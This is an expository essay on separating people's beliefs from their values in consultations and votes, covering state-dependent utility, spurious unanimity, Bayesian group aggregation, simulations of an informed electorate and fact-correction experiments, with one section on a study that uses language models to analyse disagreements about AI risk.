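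The reasoning also requires $100 to be worth as much to her after a flood as in a dry year. Suppose two residents are indifferent between the two bets. One thinks a flood is as likely as not and values money equally either way. The other puts the chance of a flood at one in three, but money would be worth twice as much to her if her house were under water. The two bets are therefore worth the same to her, since ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. The two residents would make the same choice between any two acts of this kind, whatever the payoffs, so we couldn't distinguish them by offering bets on the flood. Savage's method would assign both of them a probability of one half for a flood.

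Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves that the same choices always fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities. We can replace the probability p of a state with any other positive number q, as long as the new probabilities still add up to one, and multiply the utility u in that state by p/q. Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so they fit both versions, since p × u = q × (p/q × u). The probabilities in Savage's theorem are unique only if utility does not depend on the state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a "convention" that the axioms do not imply. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann both noted that the result fails without this assumption, and Savage himself was aware of the difficulty.

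### Mr Smith's bets

Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter about a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's extended version, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

Suppose he thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. Money would then be worth half as much to him, so he would prefer to bet on her survival. His choices would meet all of Savage's conditions, and the theorist would calculate that he puts her chance of survival at two in three. If he would be so devastated by her death that money meant nothing to him, he would bet as though he were certain she would live, and again nothing in his choices would show that anything was wrong.

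Sometimes the theorist can see from the choices that the method has failed. In another version, losing his wife would make Mr Smith more cautious about money, so that large prizes would add less to his satisfaction. The theorist offers him a choice between betting on her death, which he thinks is as likely as not, and betting on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives. He prefers the second bet with $100 at stake, but the first with $9 at stake. These preferences break the condition about the size of the prize.

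Savage replied that the payoffs should be described more fully. "$50 and she lives" and "$50 and she dies" are different consequences, so Mr Smith can value them differently without breaking any rule. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and she lives" even if the operation kills her. Describing payoffs this way would also rule out, by definition, the dependence that economists study when they examine how illness changes the value of money.

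The same uncertainty affects ordinary policy questions. A worker may support generous unemployment benefits because she expects to lose her job. Her colleague may support them because he would need the money badly if he lost his, even though he thinks that is unlikely. A consultation also has less information than Savage assumed he had. He assumed that he knew a person's preferences among every possible act, with the payoff in each state fixed in advance. Anna has expressed a view on only one ban, and she is unsure what she would get from it in each case.

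### What further data would separate them

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the proposed solutions rely on data "well beyond choices over acts". For a consultation, the simplest addition is to ask people what they expect. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) recommends this to economists because observed choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations. He recommends asking people to state their expectations as probabilities.

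To tell Anna from Ben, the organiser would have to measure their beliefs and also ask about a second policy. Suppose both believe that stricter safety rules would raise the chance of avoiding early deaths by 0.3 while leaving the reactors in place, and both score the rules at 0.3. Each therefore gives avoiding early deaths a weight of 1. Anna says the ban would raise the chance by 0.4, which accounts for her whole score. Ben says it would have no effect on that chance, so his score of 0.4 must come from something else.

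That calculation assumes that Anna and Ben reported their beliefs honestly, used those beliefs when scoring the policies, and used the scoring scale consistently. It also assumes that the organiser listed every objective that matters to them. If Ben also expected the ban to lower his electricity bill, his unexplained 0.4 might come entirely from that expectation and not from disliking reactors as such.

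Another approach is to change people's beliefs and see whether their support changes. Drèze describes two ways probabilities can shift, through a person's own actions and through new information. In his example, a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores hears that a storm is building. He may meet no storm, suffer minor damage or lose his mast. His bets on these outcomes depend both on how likely he thinks each one is and on how much money would be worth to him in each case, so the bets alone cannot separate the two. But he can take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely if the storm comes, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, which changes the chance of meeting the storm. Together these options are enough to separate his beliefs from his utilities across all three outcomes, though neither is enough alone.

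Drèze has to assume that taking on a crew does not change how the sailor values money in each outcome, and that the probabilities of the different forecasts are known. He concedes that the condition for complete separation is unlikely to hold in many, or even most, situations. Drèze and Rustichini (2004) explain in *State-dependent utility and decision theory* that the separation may be only partial when a person can influence only some of the events.

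In a survey experiment, the organiser could give accurate information about reactors to a random half of the participants. According to the formula, the change in someone's support should equal their weight on avoiding early deaths multiplied by the change in their belief. Anna's belief and support would both fall by 0.5, and Ben's would both fall by 0.1, so both would have a weight of 1. This works only if the information changes that belief and nothing else. A leaflet about deaths from coal might also make participants care more about air pollution or trust the organisers less. And because each participant either gets the leaflet or doesn't, comparing the two halves shows an average effect, which may not match the effect on either Anna or Ben.

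Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a third approach, in which the researcher supplies the probabilities. Mr Smith would compare lotteries with stated odds over combinations such as "$50 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies". Because his own forecast would no longer matter, his answers would show how much money is worth to him in each case. With that information, the researcher could work out his beliefs from his ordinary bets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises the result. It assumes that both sets of preferences follow the usual rules of expected utility and agree within each state. The equivalent question for Ben would be whether he would want the ban if it had no effect on deaths. A later section examines questions of this kind.

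However, nobody can offer Mr Smith a real choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices", since nothing Mr Smith does could confirm what he says about them. Baccelli still concludes that a complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, at least where people cannot influence the events in question. He qualifies this in his 2019 paper. Given further assumptions, choices can sometimes reveal the beliefs of people who do not maximise expected utility, but the problem remains for those who do.

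This makes it hard to learn people's ends from their votes. A vote on a policy can meet the condition that Konya and colleagues set for detecting will and still mix ends with forecasts. An organiser can either take people's word about what they expect or change what they vote on. Konya and colleagues do the second in *Chain of Alignment*, where they ask the public about objectives and leave the forecasts to experts. Drèze mentions a similar division in medicine, where people often say that a decision should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities.

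## Agreement and disagreement that come from different beliefs

How people vote on a policy depends on what they expect it to do as well as what they want. Two people may therefore vote the same way while expecting opposite results, and two people who want the same thing may vote on opposite sides.

### Four pairs of voters

The two supporters of the visa scheme described earlier expected it to have opposite effects on immigration. Suppose voters care only about the level of immigration and support the scheme if they expect it to move immigration in the direction they want. Any two voters form one of four kinds of pair (the examples are invented).

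| Pair | What they want | What they expect | Vote | Vote if both knew the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wants, same position | Both want more immigration | Both expect a rise | 2–0 | 2–0 or 0–2 |
| Same wants, opposed positions | Both want more immigration | One expects a rise, the other a fall | 1–1 | 2–0 or 0–2 |
| Opposed wants, same position | One wants more, the other less | The first expects a rise, the second a fall | 2–0 | 1–1 |
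| Opposed wants, opposed positions | One wants more, the other less | Both expect a rise | 1–1 | 1–1 |

A count of 2–0 could come from either the first pair or the third. The first pair shares an aim, so both voters would change sides if the scheme turned out to reduce immigration. Learning the true effect would split the third pair, because those voters agree only on how to vote.

A count of 1–1 is just as ambiguous. The second pair looks divided, but settling one factual question would end the dispute. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) suggests that much political disagreement is of this kind, since people all want peace and prosperity but differ over how to get them. (A later section describes consultations that found near-unanimous support for objectives.) Only the fourth pair's split vote reflects a conflict over ends, which no evidence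 about the scheme would remove.

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer distinguish three kinds of consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). *Normative* consensus is agreement on the values that should drive the decision, *epistemic* consensus is agreement on what the options would lead to, and *preference* consensus is agreement on what to do. The first pair has all three. The second has only normative consensus, the third only preference consensus, and the fourth only epistemic consensus.

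Dryzek and Niemeyer think deliberation should aim for what they call meta-consensus, and that a group doesn't need full agreement of any of these kinds. In a meta-consensus, people who still disagree accept that the other side's values are legitimate, that its beliefs are credible and that the group is choosing from a sensible set of options. The third pair could vote 2–0 without any meta-consensus, because neither voter has had a reason to ask what the other expects.

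### Spurious unanimity

The third pair's agreement is an example of *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on an action because their differences in wants and beliefs cancel out. Mongin (2015) introduced the term in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, to attack the Pareto principle. This basic assumption of welfare economics holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

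Mongin imagines a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, rapidly modernising neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the traditional way of life to disappear, and expects the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods, people and techniques to end it. The rest of the population treasures that way of life, but expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to build it as soon as they agree. Mongin holds that their unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build it.

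Mongin argues that anyone choosing on society's behalf needs reasons for the choice. People's preference for an option is not such a reason, because it may express only a taste or overlook important effects. The Pareto principle also limits the chooser to considering what individuals prefer and why. In the bridge example, people's reasons conflict, and the principle offers no way to decide between them. The vote therefore hasn't shown that the bridge is a good idea, though it may still be one. Mongin stresses that nobody in the example is irrational.

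The second step is the most open to challenge. Someone who thinks people are entitled to what they jointly ask for, whatever their reasons, will see the shared preference as a reason in itself.

Gilboa and colleagues make the same point with a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either may back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so fighting is worthwhile to him only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. At 85%, for example, he expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. They can't both have an 85% chance of winning, so at least one of them is badly overconfident. Yet because both prefer to fight, the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel too. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

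Such cases can arise from very little disagreement. Mongin shows that, on Savage's assumptions, if two people have different probabilities and rank some two outcomes in opposite orders, they agree spuriously on infinitely many choices. Suppose one person puts the chance of rain at 30% and another at 20%, and consider the event that it either rains, or stays dry and a fair die shows one or two. The first person puts the chance of this event at 0.3 + 0.7 × ⅓, or about 53%, and the second at 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 47%. If the first wants more immigration and the second wants less, both would prefer a policy of raising immigration if the event happens and cutting it otherwise to the reverse policy. No government would propose such a policy, and the theorem does not show how often real consultations produce spurious agreement.

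### A project that loses either way

In another invented example, two shopkeepers are voting on a tram stop between their shops, which would cost each of them 0.1. If passengers turn left when they get off, the first shopkeeper gains 1 and the second loses 1. If they turn right, the reverse happens. Each shopkeeper is 90% sure that passengers will turn towards his own shop, so each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, and both vote for the stop.

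Whichever way the passengers turn, one shopkeeper ends up 0.9 better off and the other 1.1 worse off, for a total of −0.2. An official willing to add the two men's gains and losses can therefore see that the stop is a bad investment without knowing which of them is right.

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied this kind of conflict in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They considered groups that combine their members' probabilities, separately combine their members' utilities, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. This keeps forecasts apart from wants, but Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that no procedure of this kind can always respect unanimous approval unless it is dictatorial. In the tram stop example, averaging the shopkeepers' probabilities gives a 50% chance that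 passengers turn left, and adding their utilities gives −0.2 whichever way passengers turn. The group therefore rejects a stop that both shopkeepers approve.

The tram stop also shows how dictatorship comes into it. Suppose the group gives the first shopkeeper's gains and losses a weight of *w* and the second's a weight of 1 − *w*, and puts the chance that passengers turn left at *q*. If the stop costs each shopkeeper *c*, its value to the group is:

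(2*w* − 1)(2*q* − 1) − *c*

With equal weights the first part is zero, so the group rejects the stop whatever it costs. But both shopkeepers approve of it at any cost below 0.8. To agree with them every time, the group needs (2*w* − 1)(2*q* − 1) to be at least 0.8. If *q* lies between the shopkeepers' own figures of 0.1 and 0.9, this is possible only when *w* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, or when *w* is 0 and *q* is 0.1. In either case, the group has to adopt one man's wants and beliefs and ignore the other's.

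The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar conflict in 1968, as Gilboa and colleagues recount. Several experts each supply both probabilities and utilities. All of them may prefer one option, even though another has a higher expected utility when calculated from their average probabilities and average utilities. Raiffa thought the second option was the right choice.

Gilboa and colleagues also keep beliefs and wants separate, but weaken the unanimity requirement instead. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society must be indifferent too, but only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. Extra conditions keep all the weights positive. Society can then reject both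 the duel and the tram stop.

People who are unsure of the exact odds may express their beliefs as a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that a variant of the unanimity principle can conflict with respect for people's tastes even when everyone has the same range.

People can also agree on a belief that they would give up if they shared what they knew. In Mongin's example, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both say odd. Since white is rare, only someone who drew a white ball would say odd, expecting it to be the only one. An observer who hears both answers should therefore conclude that both people drew white and that the number is even. If the two had heard each other's answers,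 they would have worked this out and changed their minds.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa and colleagues' rule. When people hold private information, the rule can require society to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the rule would also know enough to pool the information. In a consultation, participants can pool some of it themselves by discussing the evidence before they vote.

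### Does such agreement deserve respect?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends agreement without shared reasons in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For example, people may agree that the law should protect endangered species, although some believe that humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems and others hope that obscure species will yield new medicines. Sunstein argues that such agreements let people with deep differences live together and show one another respect, because nobody has to give up their fundamental convictions when a decision goes against them. These agreements also save time, which matters to judges with many cases to decide. He accepts that such an agreement can be unjust, and that people sometimes need to examine the theory behind it.

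This is a strong defence of the coalition for the endangered species law, but a much weaker defence of the duel. The law's supporters could all get what they want, since a law can honour a duty to nature, stabilise ecosystems and preserve sources of medicine at the same time, whereas only one gentleman can win the duel.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates the two cases. They note that we usually welcome trade between people with different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. Their test therefore requires both that everyone approve and that everyone would still approve if they all shared some single set of beliefs. The tram stop fails because the first shopkeeper would approve only if the chance that passengers turn left were above 55%, and the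 second only if it were below 45%. The duel fails for the same reason. The species law passes if one set of beliefs could support all of its supporters' hopes. The shared beliefs need not be true, so a policy that passes may still disappoint everyone.

Mongin would reject some agreements even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In a second version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, while the "sentimentalists" feel the opposite, but both groups favor the bridge on balance. Mongin argues that an observer still has to decide which effects are good, and that the Pareto principle does not settle this. That is a fair objection to treating unanimity as proof that the bridge is good. But neither group is relying on a mistake, and both would like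 the outcome less if the bridge were not built. An official has more reason to worry about the original version, in which one group is wrong about what the bridge will do.

Qu cites several other economists who would act on that worry. They claim that society may be better off if it restricts trades that depend on incompatible beliefs. The shopkeepers could reply that adults may take risks with their own property. Participants in a consultation would find that reply harder to make, because a public decision also binds people who did not take part.

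Agreement can have authority without being good evidence of what people want. Mongin leaves aside the democratic principle that what citizens decide should be carried out. If every voter chose the same candidate for tactical reasons, her win would be legitimate even if some of them thought her the worst on the ballot. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for this principle, but not one serious enough to call it into question. So an official may be bound to introduce the visa scheme after a unanimous vote, but should not tell ministers that the public wants more immigration.

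### Tracing disagreements about AI to their source

When people disagree, it would help to know whether they want different things or expect different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find out by using language models to analyse arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence. The arguments came from 463 transcripts of long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded between 2018 and April 2025 with 408 speakers.

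The models divided each conversation by topic and summarised what the guest said about AI. They then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding unstated premises where the argument needed them. They sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and moral or evaluative judgements. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

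The conclusions on whether AI might cause human extinction included 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic ones. Matching each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and the models labelled 1,072 of them as real disagreements. They then searched each of these for the "root divergence", the first conflict between premises that did not depend on an earlier conflict. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that designers can control how AI behaves, while Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, thinks controlling a superintelligent system is impossible. The models classified this root divergence as factual, which here means only that the speakers stated their claims without explaining them, as the question remains unsettled.

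The root of the disagreement was a causal claim in about 37% of the pairs, a forecast in 27%, a factual claim in 19%, a definition in 17% and a moral judgement in only 1%. (The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100.) Causal claims, forecasts and factual claims were therefore the root of roughly four in five disagreements. On employment, where there were only 39 disagreeing pairs, the root was a causal claim in 59% and a moral judgement in none.

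On these figures, most of the guests who disagree resemble the second pair of voters, who want the same thing but expect different results. There are three reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, for example, they supplied the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. A model may well supply a value that almost everybody holds, and so miss a disagreement about values. Second, the pairs reuse the same 69 conclusions, so one optimistic argument can appear in up to 43 pairs. Third, the guests are not a cross-section of the public. Researchers and technology executives make up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and 88% are men.

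The study's September 2026 revision scored 9,182 pairs on existential risk. It traced 19.0% of the disagreements to facts, much as before, but 11.1% to evaluations, about nine times the earlier share. Values still account for a minority of the disagreements, but their share depends on how the researchers do the analysis.

Truong and colleagues checked the extraction mainly by comparing models. Two models did each task independently, and a third evaluated and combined their work. In the 2025 version, all three agreed at least 75% of the time on every task. The revised version reports that, on existential risk, the three models agreed on whether a pair contained a disagreement in 86.4% of cases. Both independent models found the conflict in 74.2% of cases, but they agreed on exactly where it lay in only 59.9%. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time. High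 agreement shows that the procedure is fairly consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

A method's design can also prevent it from finding that a disagreement comes from different beliefs. Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026) built *TruthSplit*, a system for comparing political perspectives. It takes an argument's claims and premises as given and describes how people with six different worldviews, such as libertarian and communist, would interpret them. Given an argument that a universal basic income would reduce poverty, it presents libertarians as objecting to compulsory redistribution and social democrats as approving of collective welfare. It can report that worldviews rely on different empirical assumptions, but because the stated premises stay fixed, it would not show that two people disagree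 because one of them doubts that the payments would reduce poverty. Stieger and colleagues mainly asked 3 philosophy students and 52 other participants whether the system was usable and clear. They left checking whether its explanations are correct to future work.

Truong and colleagues suggest that research may resolve differences over facts and causes, whereas differences over values may need negotiation. An official who mistook the second pair of voters for the fourth would start negotiations between two people who both want more immigration, when they need a better forecast.

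## Positions that rest on factual error

A better forecast can settle an argument between two voters, and it can also show people that the policy they support would defeat their own purpose. The formula for support suggests a way to measure what Konya and colleagues call the misinformed part of a person's will, the part that would change if their beliefs were correct. We calculate a person's support from their own beliefs, calculate it again from correct beliefs with the same weights, and take the difference. In the reactor example, Anna's support for the ban fell from 0.4 to −0.1, so the misinformed part of her position was 0.5. Ben's fell from 0.4 to 0.3, so his was 0.1.

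This measures how much a person's errors affect their position, not how many errors they make. For example, the resident's support for closing her street to cars was 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2, or 0.1. Suppose the plan would really raise the chance of a quiet street by only 0.4 and lower the shops' chance of surviving by only 0.1. She is wrong about both, but her corrected support is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1, which is still 0.1 because her errors cancel out. If an organiser corrected only her belief about the shops, her support would rise to 0.2, away from her informed preference.

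The correct belief can also be hard to identify. Nobody knows whether the shops will survive, so an organiser can usually offer only the probability that the evidence supports, and experts may disagree about that.

### Not knowing, being wrong and misunderstanding

A hypothetical country charges a higher rate of income tax on earnings above 100,000. The government proposes to raise that rate by five percentage points, and three residents who each earn 101,000 oppose the plan. Ines does not know where the threshold is. Tom is sure it is 30,000, so he expects to pay an extra 3,550. Farah knows the threshold, but she thinks that anyone who crosses it pays the higher rate on everything they earn, so she expects to pay an extra 5,050. Each of them would actually pay 50 more, because the higher rate applies only to their last 1,000.

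Ines does not know the threshold, Tom is wrong about it, and Farah knows it but misunderstands how tax bands work. If a survey asked for the threshold, Farah would get full marks and the other two would score zero, although Tom's false belief may explain his opposition and Ines may have no belief about the threshold at all. Telling all three the right figure would correct Tom and might help Ines form a view, but Farah would still need someone to explain the bands.

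Their opposition may not rest entirely on error. Tom might also think that high earners already pay their fair share, and he could still oppose the plan for that reason after learning that it would cost him only 50.

### Simulating an informed public

Researchers cannot correct every respondent's beliefs, but some political scientists try to estimate what people would think if they were well informed. One older method is to include questions hard enough that poorly informed people answer "don't know", and then ignore those people. In *The case for modelled democracy*, the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) repeats the political scientist Scott Althaus's objection that the people excluded come mostly from certain social groups, so the needs and values of those groups are missing from the result.

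A simulation keeps all respondents in the analysis. The researcher asks people for their positions and demographic details, and tests their political knowledge with questions such as who holds a particular office or which party controls the legislature. A statistical model then estimates how positions vary with knowledge among otherwise similar people. Finally, the researcher uses the model to predict how each person would answer if they had the highest level of knowledge and everything else about them stayed the same.

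In the simplest version, with invented numbers, 40% of people are poorly informed and 60% are well informed. A policy is approved by 60% of the poorly informed and 45% of the well informed, so actual support is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45%, or 51%. If the poorly informed came to think like the well informed, support would fall to 45%, and the policy would lose its majority.

But the two groups may differ in more than knowledge. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, 40 are poorly informed (30 young and 10 old) and 60 are well informed (15 young and 45 old). Suppose also that 67.5% of the young and 37.5% of the old approve, however much they know. These figures produce the same survey results as before: 60% approval among the poorly informed, 45% among the well informed and 51% overall. Yet informing everyone would not change overall approval, because the gap comes entirely from age. The researcher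 therefore compares well informed and poorly informed people of the same age, and does the same for income, education, religion and so on.

Knowledge may also push different people in different directions. Learning how a rent cap works might make tenants more likely to support it and landlords less likely. The models therefore include an *interaction* between knowledge and group:

log-odds of support = a + b × knowledge + c × landlord + d × (knowledge × landlord)

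Expressing probabilities as log-odds keeps the model's predictions between 0 and 100%. "Landlord" is 1 for a landlord and 0 for a tenant. The effect of knowledge is b for tenants and b + d for landlords, so it can be positive for one group and negative for the other. Without the last term, the effect would have to be in the same direction for both groups.

### How large the simulated changes are

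In *How smart is the American voter?*, the political scientist Larry Bartels describes his 1996 study of the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, which compared how people voted with estimates of how they would have voted if "fully informed". On average, an individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many, but not all, of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. The actual winner would still have won each of the six elections.

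Althaus applied the method to survey questions about policy. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that the average difference between actual and simulated opinion was 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The second figure is smaller because some people moved towards a policy while others moved away from it. Simulated opinion was more conservative on moral questions and on the limits of government, but less conservative on social issues, the environment and equal rights. On questions about how government should operate, the correction changed the collective preference nearly half the time.

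Such shifts can matter more in elections with several parties. Simulations suggested that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish elections.

Ahlstrom-Vij also simulated an informed vote on Britain's membership of the European Union, using a 2017 survey that asked people how they had voted in the 2016 referendum. Support for Remain rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. Without controls for party identity or union membership, it rose to 55.7%, and adding a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the model reduced the simulated figure to 51.9%. The increase therefore ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points, depending on the controls. The models as he describes them contain no interaction terms, so they move every respondent who lacked the top knowledge score towards Remain.

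### What a simulation holds fixed

Correcting someone's beliefs should not change their terminal wants. But the survey did not record terminal wants, so the model holds fixed what the survey did record, such as age, income and religion. If well informed people have different terminal wants from poorly informed people of the same age, income and religion, the model will attribute the first group's wants to the second.

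The measure of authoritarian attitudes illustrates how hard this is to avoid. Ahlstrom-Vij built it from answers to survey questions such as whether lawbreakers deserve stiffer sentences. He prefers not to control for it, because becoming informed early in life may affect whether a person develops an authoritarian disposition, and controlling for it would hide that effect. This is sensible for estimating what a person would think after a different political upbringing, but it captures too much for estimating what they would think after learning that a belief was false. The simulated voter may also have different ends, and the official would not be able to tell.

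The philosopher David Estlund also raised a worry about simulations that treat education as a sign of being informed, since other things may "travel with" education and bias the result. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that his models test knowledge directly and control for education, but he accepts that a similar worry applies to any measure. He argues that if critics can name a missing characteristic, researchers should build a model that includes it. Critics who can say only that something might be missing are, in his view, demanding a certainty that no electoral system could provide, because turnout, constituency boundaries and technical faults can all distort an ordinary election.

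This is a fair reply to someone who claims that a small chance of bias makes simulated opinion illegitimate, but it does much less to show that the estimates are accurate. People choose whether to follow politics, and those who do may well differ from their neighbours in a specific way, namely in what they care about. Surveys rarely measure this difference well, and controlling for attitudes risks removing the effect of knowledge along with the bias. A later section considers whether a government could ever be entitled to act on simulated opinion.

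The tests are another weak point, because they are mostly about politicians and institutions. In *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) used four questions to measure political knowledge in his study of American opinion between 2004 and 2016: which party had held the House of Representatives, and who were the Speaker, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. None is about guns or immigration, two of the subjects he studied. He defends such tests by pointing to evidence that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so a few questions can indicate how much someone knows across many areas.

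He describes the simulation in that study as an imaginary "knowledge pill" that makes people informed and changes nothing else about them. He gave extra weight to people who were better or worse informed than their backgrounds predicted, so that the well informed and poorly informed groups resembled each other more closely. The estimated effect of the pill shrank over the period on immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. He takes this as evidence that facts had come to matter less to people's political preferences.

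At least part of the decline has a simpler explanation. The share of respondents who counted as fully informed rose from 11% in 2004 to 47% in 2016, and Ahlstrom-Vij's simulation changes nothing for people who are already informed. If informed and uninformed people differed by ten points throughout, informing everyone would change overall opinion by 8.9 points in 2004 but by only 5.3 in 2016. Ahlstrom-Vij considers whether people had learned more, and replies that they were still far from knowing everything about politics. But his simulation only raises people to the level that the test counts as informed, so people already at that level cannot add to the effect, however much they have left to learn.

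### Giving people the facts

An experiment avoids some of these problems. If researchers choose at random who receives a fact, those who receive it should be similar on average to those who don't, even in ways nobody has measured. Researchers can also choose a fact that is relevant to the policy.

Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, combined ordinary survey analysis with experiments of this kind. The facts included whether crime was rising or falling and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that such facts significantly influenced people's political judgements, and that many Americans would hold different views if they knew them. Tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this influence, which was strongest among people with the most general knowledge. These people may find it easier to see what a new fact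 implies.

The simulations can count someone who is able to name the Chief Justice as fully informed even if that person is wrong about the crime rate. If the people used as the standard share a false belief with everyone else, raising the rest of the public to their level of knowledge will not remove it.

Public opinion on foreign aid is the best-known example of a position that rests on a factual error. Aid made up roughly 1% of American federal spending before the cuts of 2025, but people commonly guess many times that. In a poll published in early 2025 by KFF, an American health research organisation, the average guess was about a quarter of the budget. More than half of the respondents initially said the country spent too much on aid, but only about a third said so after hearing the true figure.

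A question about spending "too much" asks people to compare the amount they want with the amount they think is spent. Suppose a man thinks aid takes 25% of the budget, when it takes 1%, and would like it to take 10%. He will say that the country spends too much, though his preferred figure is ten times the real one. He may still not support a tenfold increase, because he may have arrived at 10% by cutting his guess by more than half. If he had known the true figure from the start, he might have thought 1% was plenty. Correcting his guess shows that his complaint depended on it, but does not show how much aid he wants.

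The respondents who still said "too much" after hearing the figure had other reasons. Some may think a government should spend its money on its own citizens, which could be a terminal want. Others may think corrupt officials steal the aid, and might change their minds if they learned that it usually reached the people it was meant for. The poll cannot tell these two groups apart. It may also overstate how many people really changed their minds, since respondents who have just heard that a figure is small can guess which answer it is meant to prompt.

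Correcting a figure does not always change people's attitudes. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments conducted over eleven years. Non-Hispanic Americans overestimated the share of the population born abroad. Giving them the correct share reduced their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes to immigrants may cause the exaggerated estimates rather than result from them.

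It is unclear why the two corrections work so differently, since both concern a quantity that people think is too large. Perhaps few people have any direct experience of foreign aid, so the size of the budget is most of what they think they know about it. But people see changes from immigration in their own towns and hear about its effects on wages, housing and crime, so a national percentage may matter little to them even when they accept it. This explanation is a guess, and the two sets of studies also asked different questions in different years.

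Taxation also raises the question of which factual beliefs matter to people's positions. Economists often discuss taxes in terms of efficiency, such as how much a higher rate would discourage people from working. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stefanie Stantcheva (2021) surveyed large samples of Americans about income and estate taxes. Their support for progressive taxes was more closely related to their views about fairness, about who gains from redistribution and about government than to their beliefs about efficiency.

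This correlation could arise if people adopt beliefs that suit the policy they already favour, so Stantcheva also ran an experiment with short instructional videos. One explained how taxes redistribute income, another how they affect economic behaviour, and a third covered both and the trade-off between them. The redistribution and combined videos increased support for progressive taxes, but the one on economic behaviour had little effect.

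For many of her respondents, then, a mistaken belief about incentives probably isn't why they hold their position, and an official who corrected it should not expect them to change their minds. The experiment does not show that fairness is their terminal want, though, because learning who gains from a tax is also learning a fact. A viewer might support a higher tax on the rich because she thinks it is fair in itself, or because she expects a more equal country to have less crime.

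The successful videos could also have worked without correcting any false beliefs. The economist Conlon studies how people choose when they overlook some features of a choice and information affects which ones they notice. Information about a feature may change someone's choice by making them notice a feature they had been neglecting, so researchers may be wrong to make the natural assumption that the change reveals how much the feature matters to that person. Someone who already knew that a tax helped poor families might support it more after watching a video about poor families simply because she now has them in mind. Her beliefs would be the same, so the change in her support would not measure the misinformed part of her position.

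### When a correction changes nothing

The formula multiplies the change in a belief by the weight on the objective, so the result is zero if either is zero. A correction that has no effect can therefore be interpreted in several ways.

Suppose a man opposes a new bypass and tells a survey it will cost 200 million. An organiser tells him it will cost 50 million, and he opposes it as strongly as before. He may not believe her, perhaps because the last road in the area went far over budget. He may believe her but object because he expects noise, in which case cost was never the relevant fact. Or he may want to keep the meadow the bypass would cross, for the meadow's own sake.

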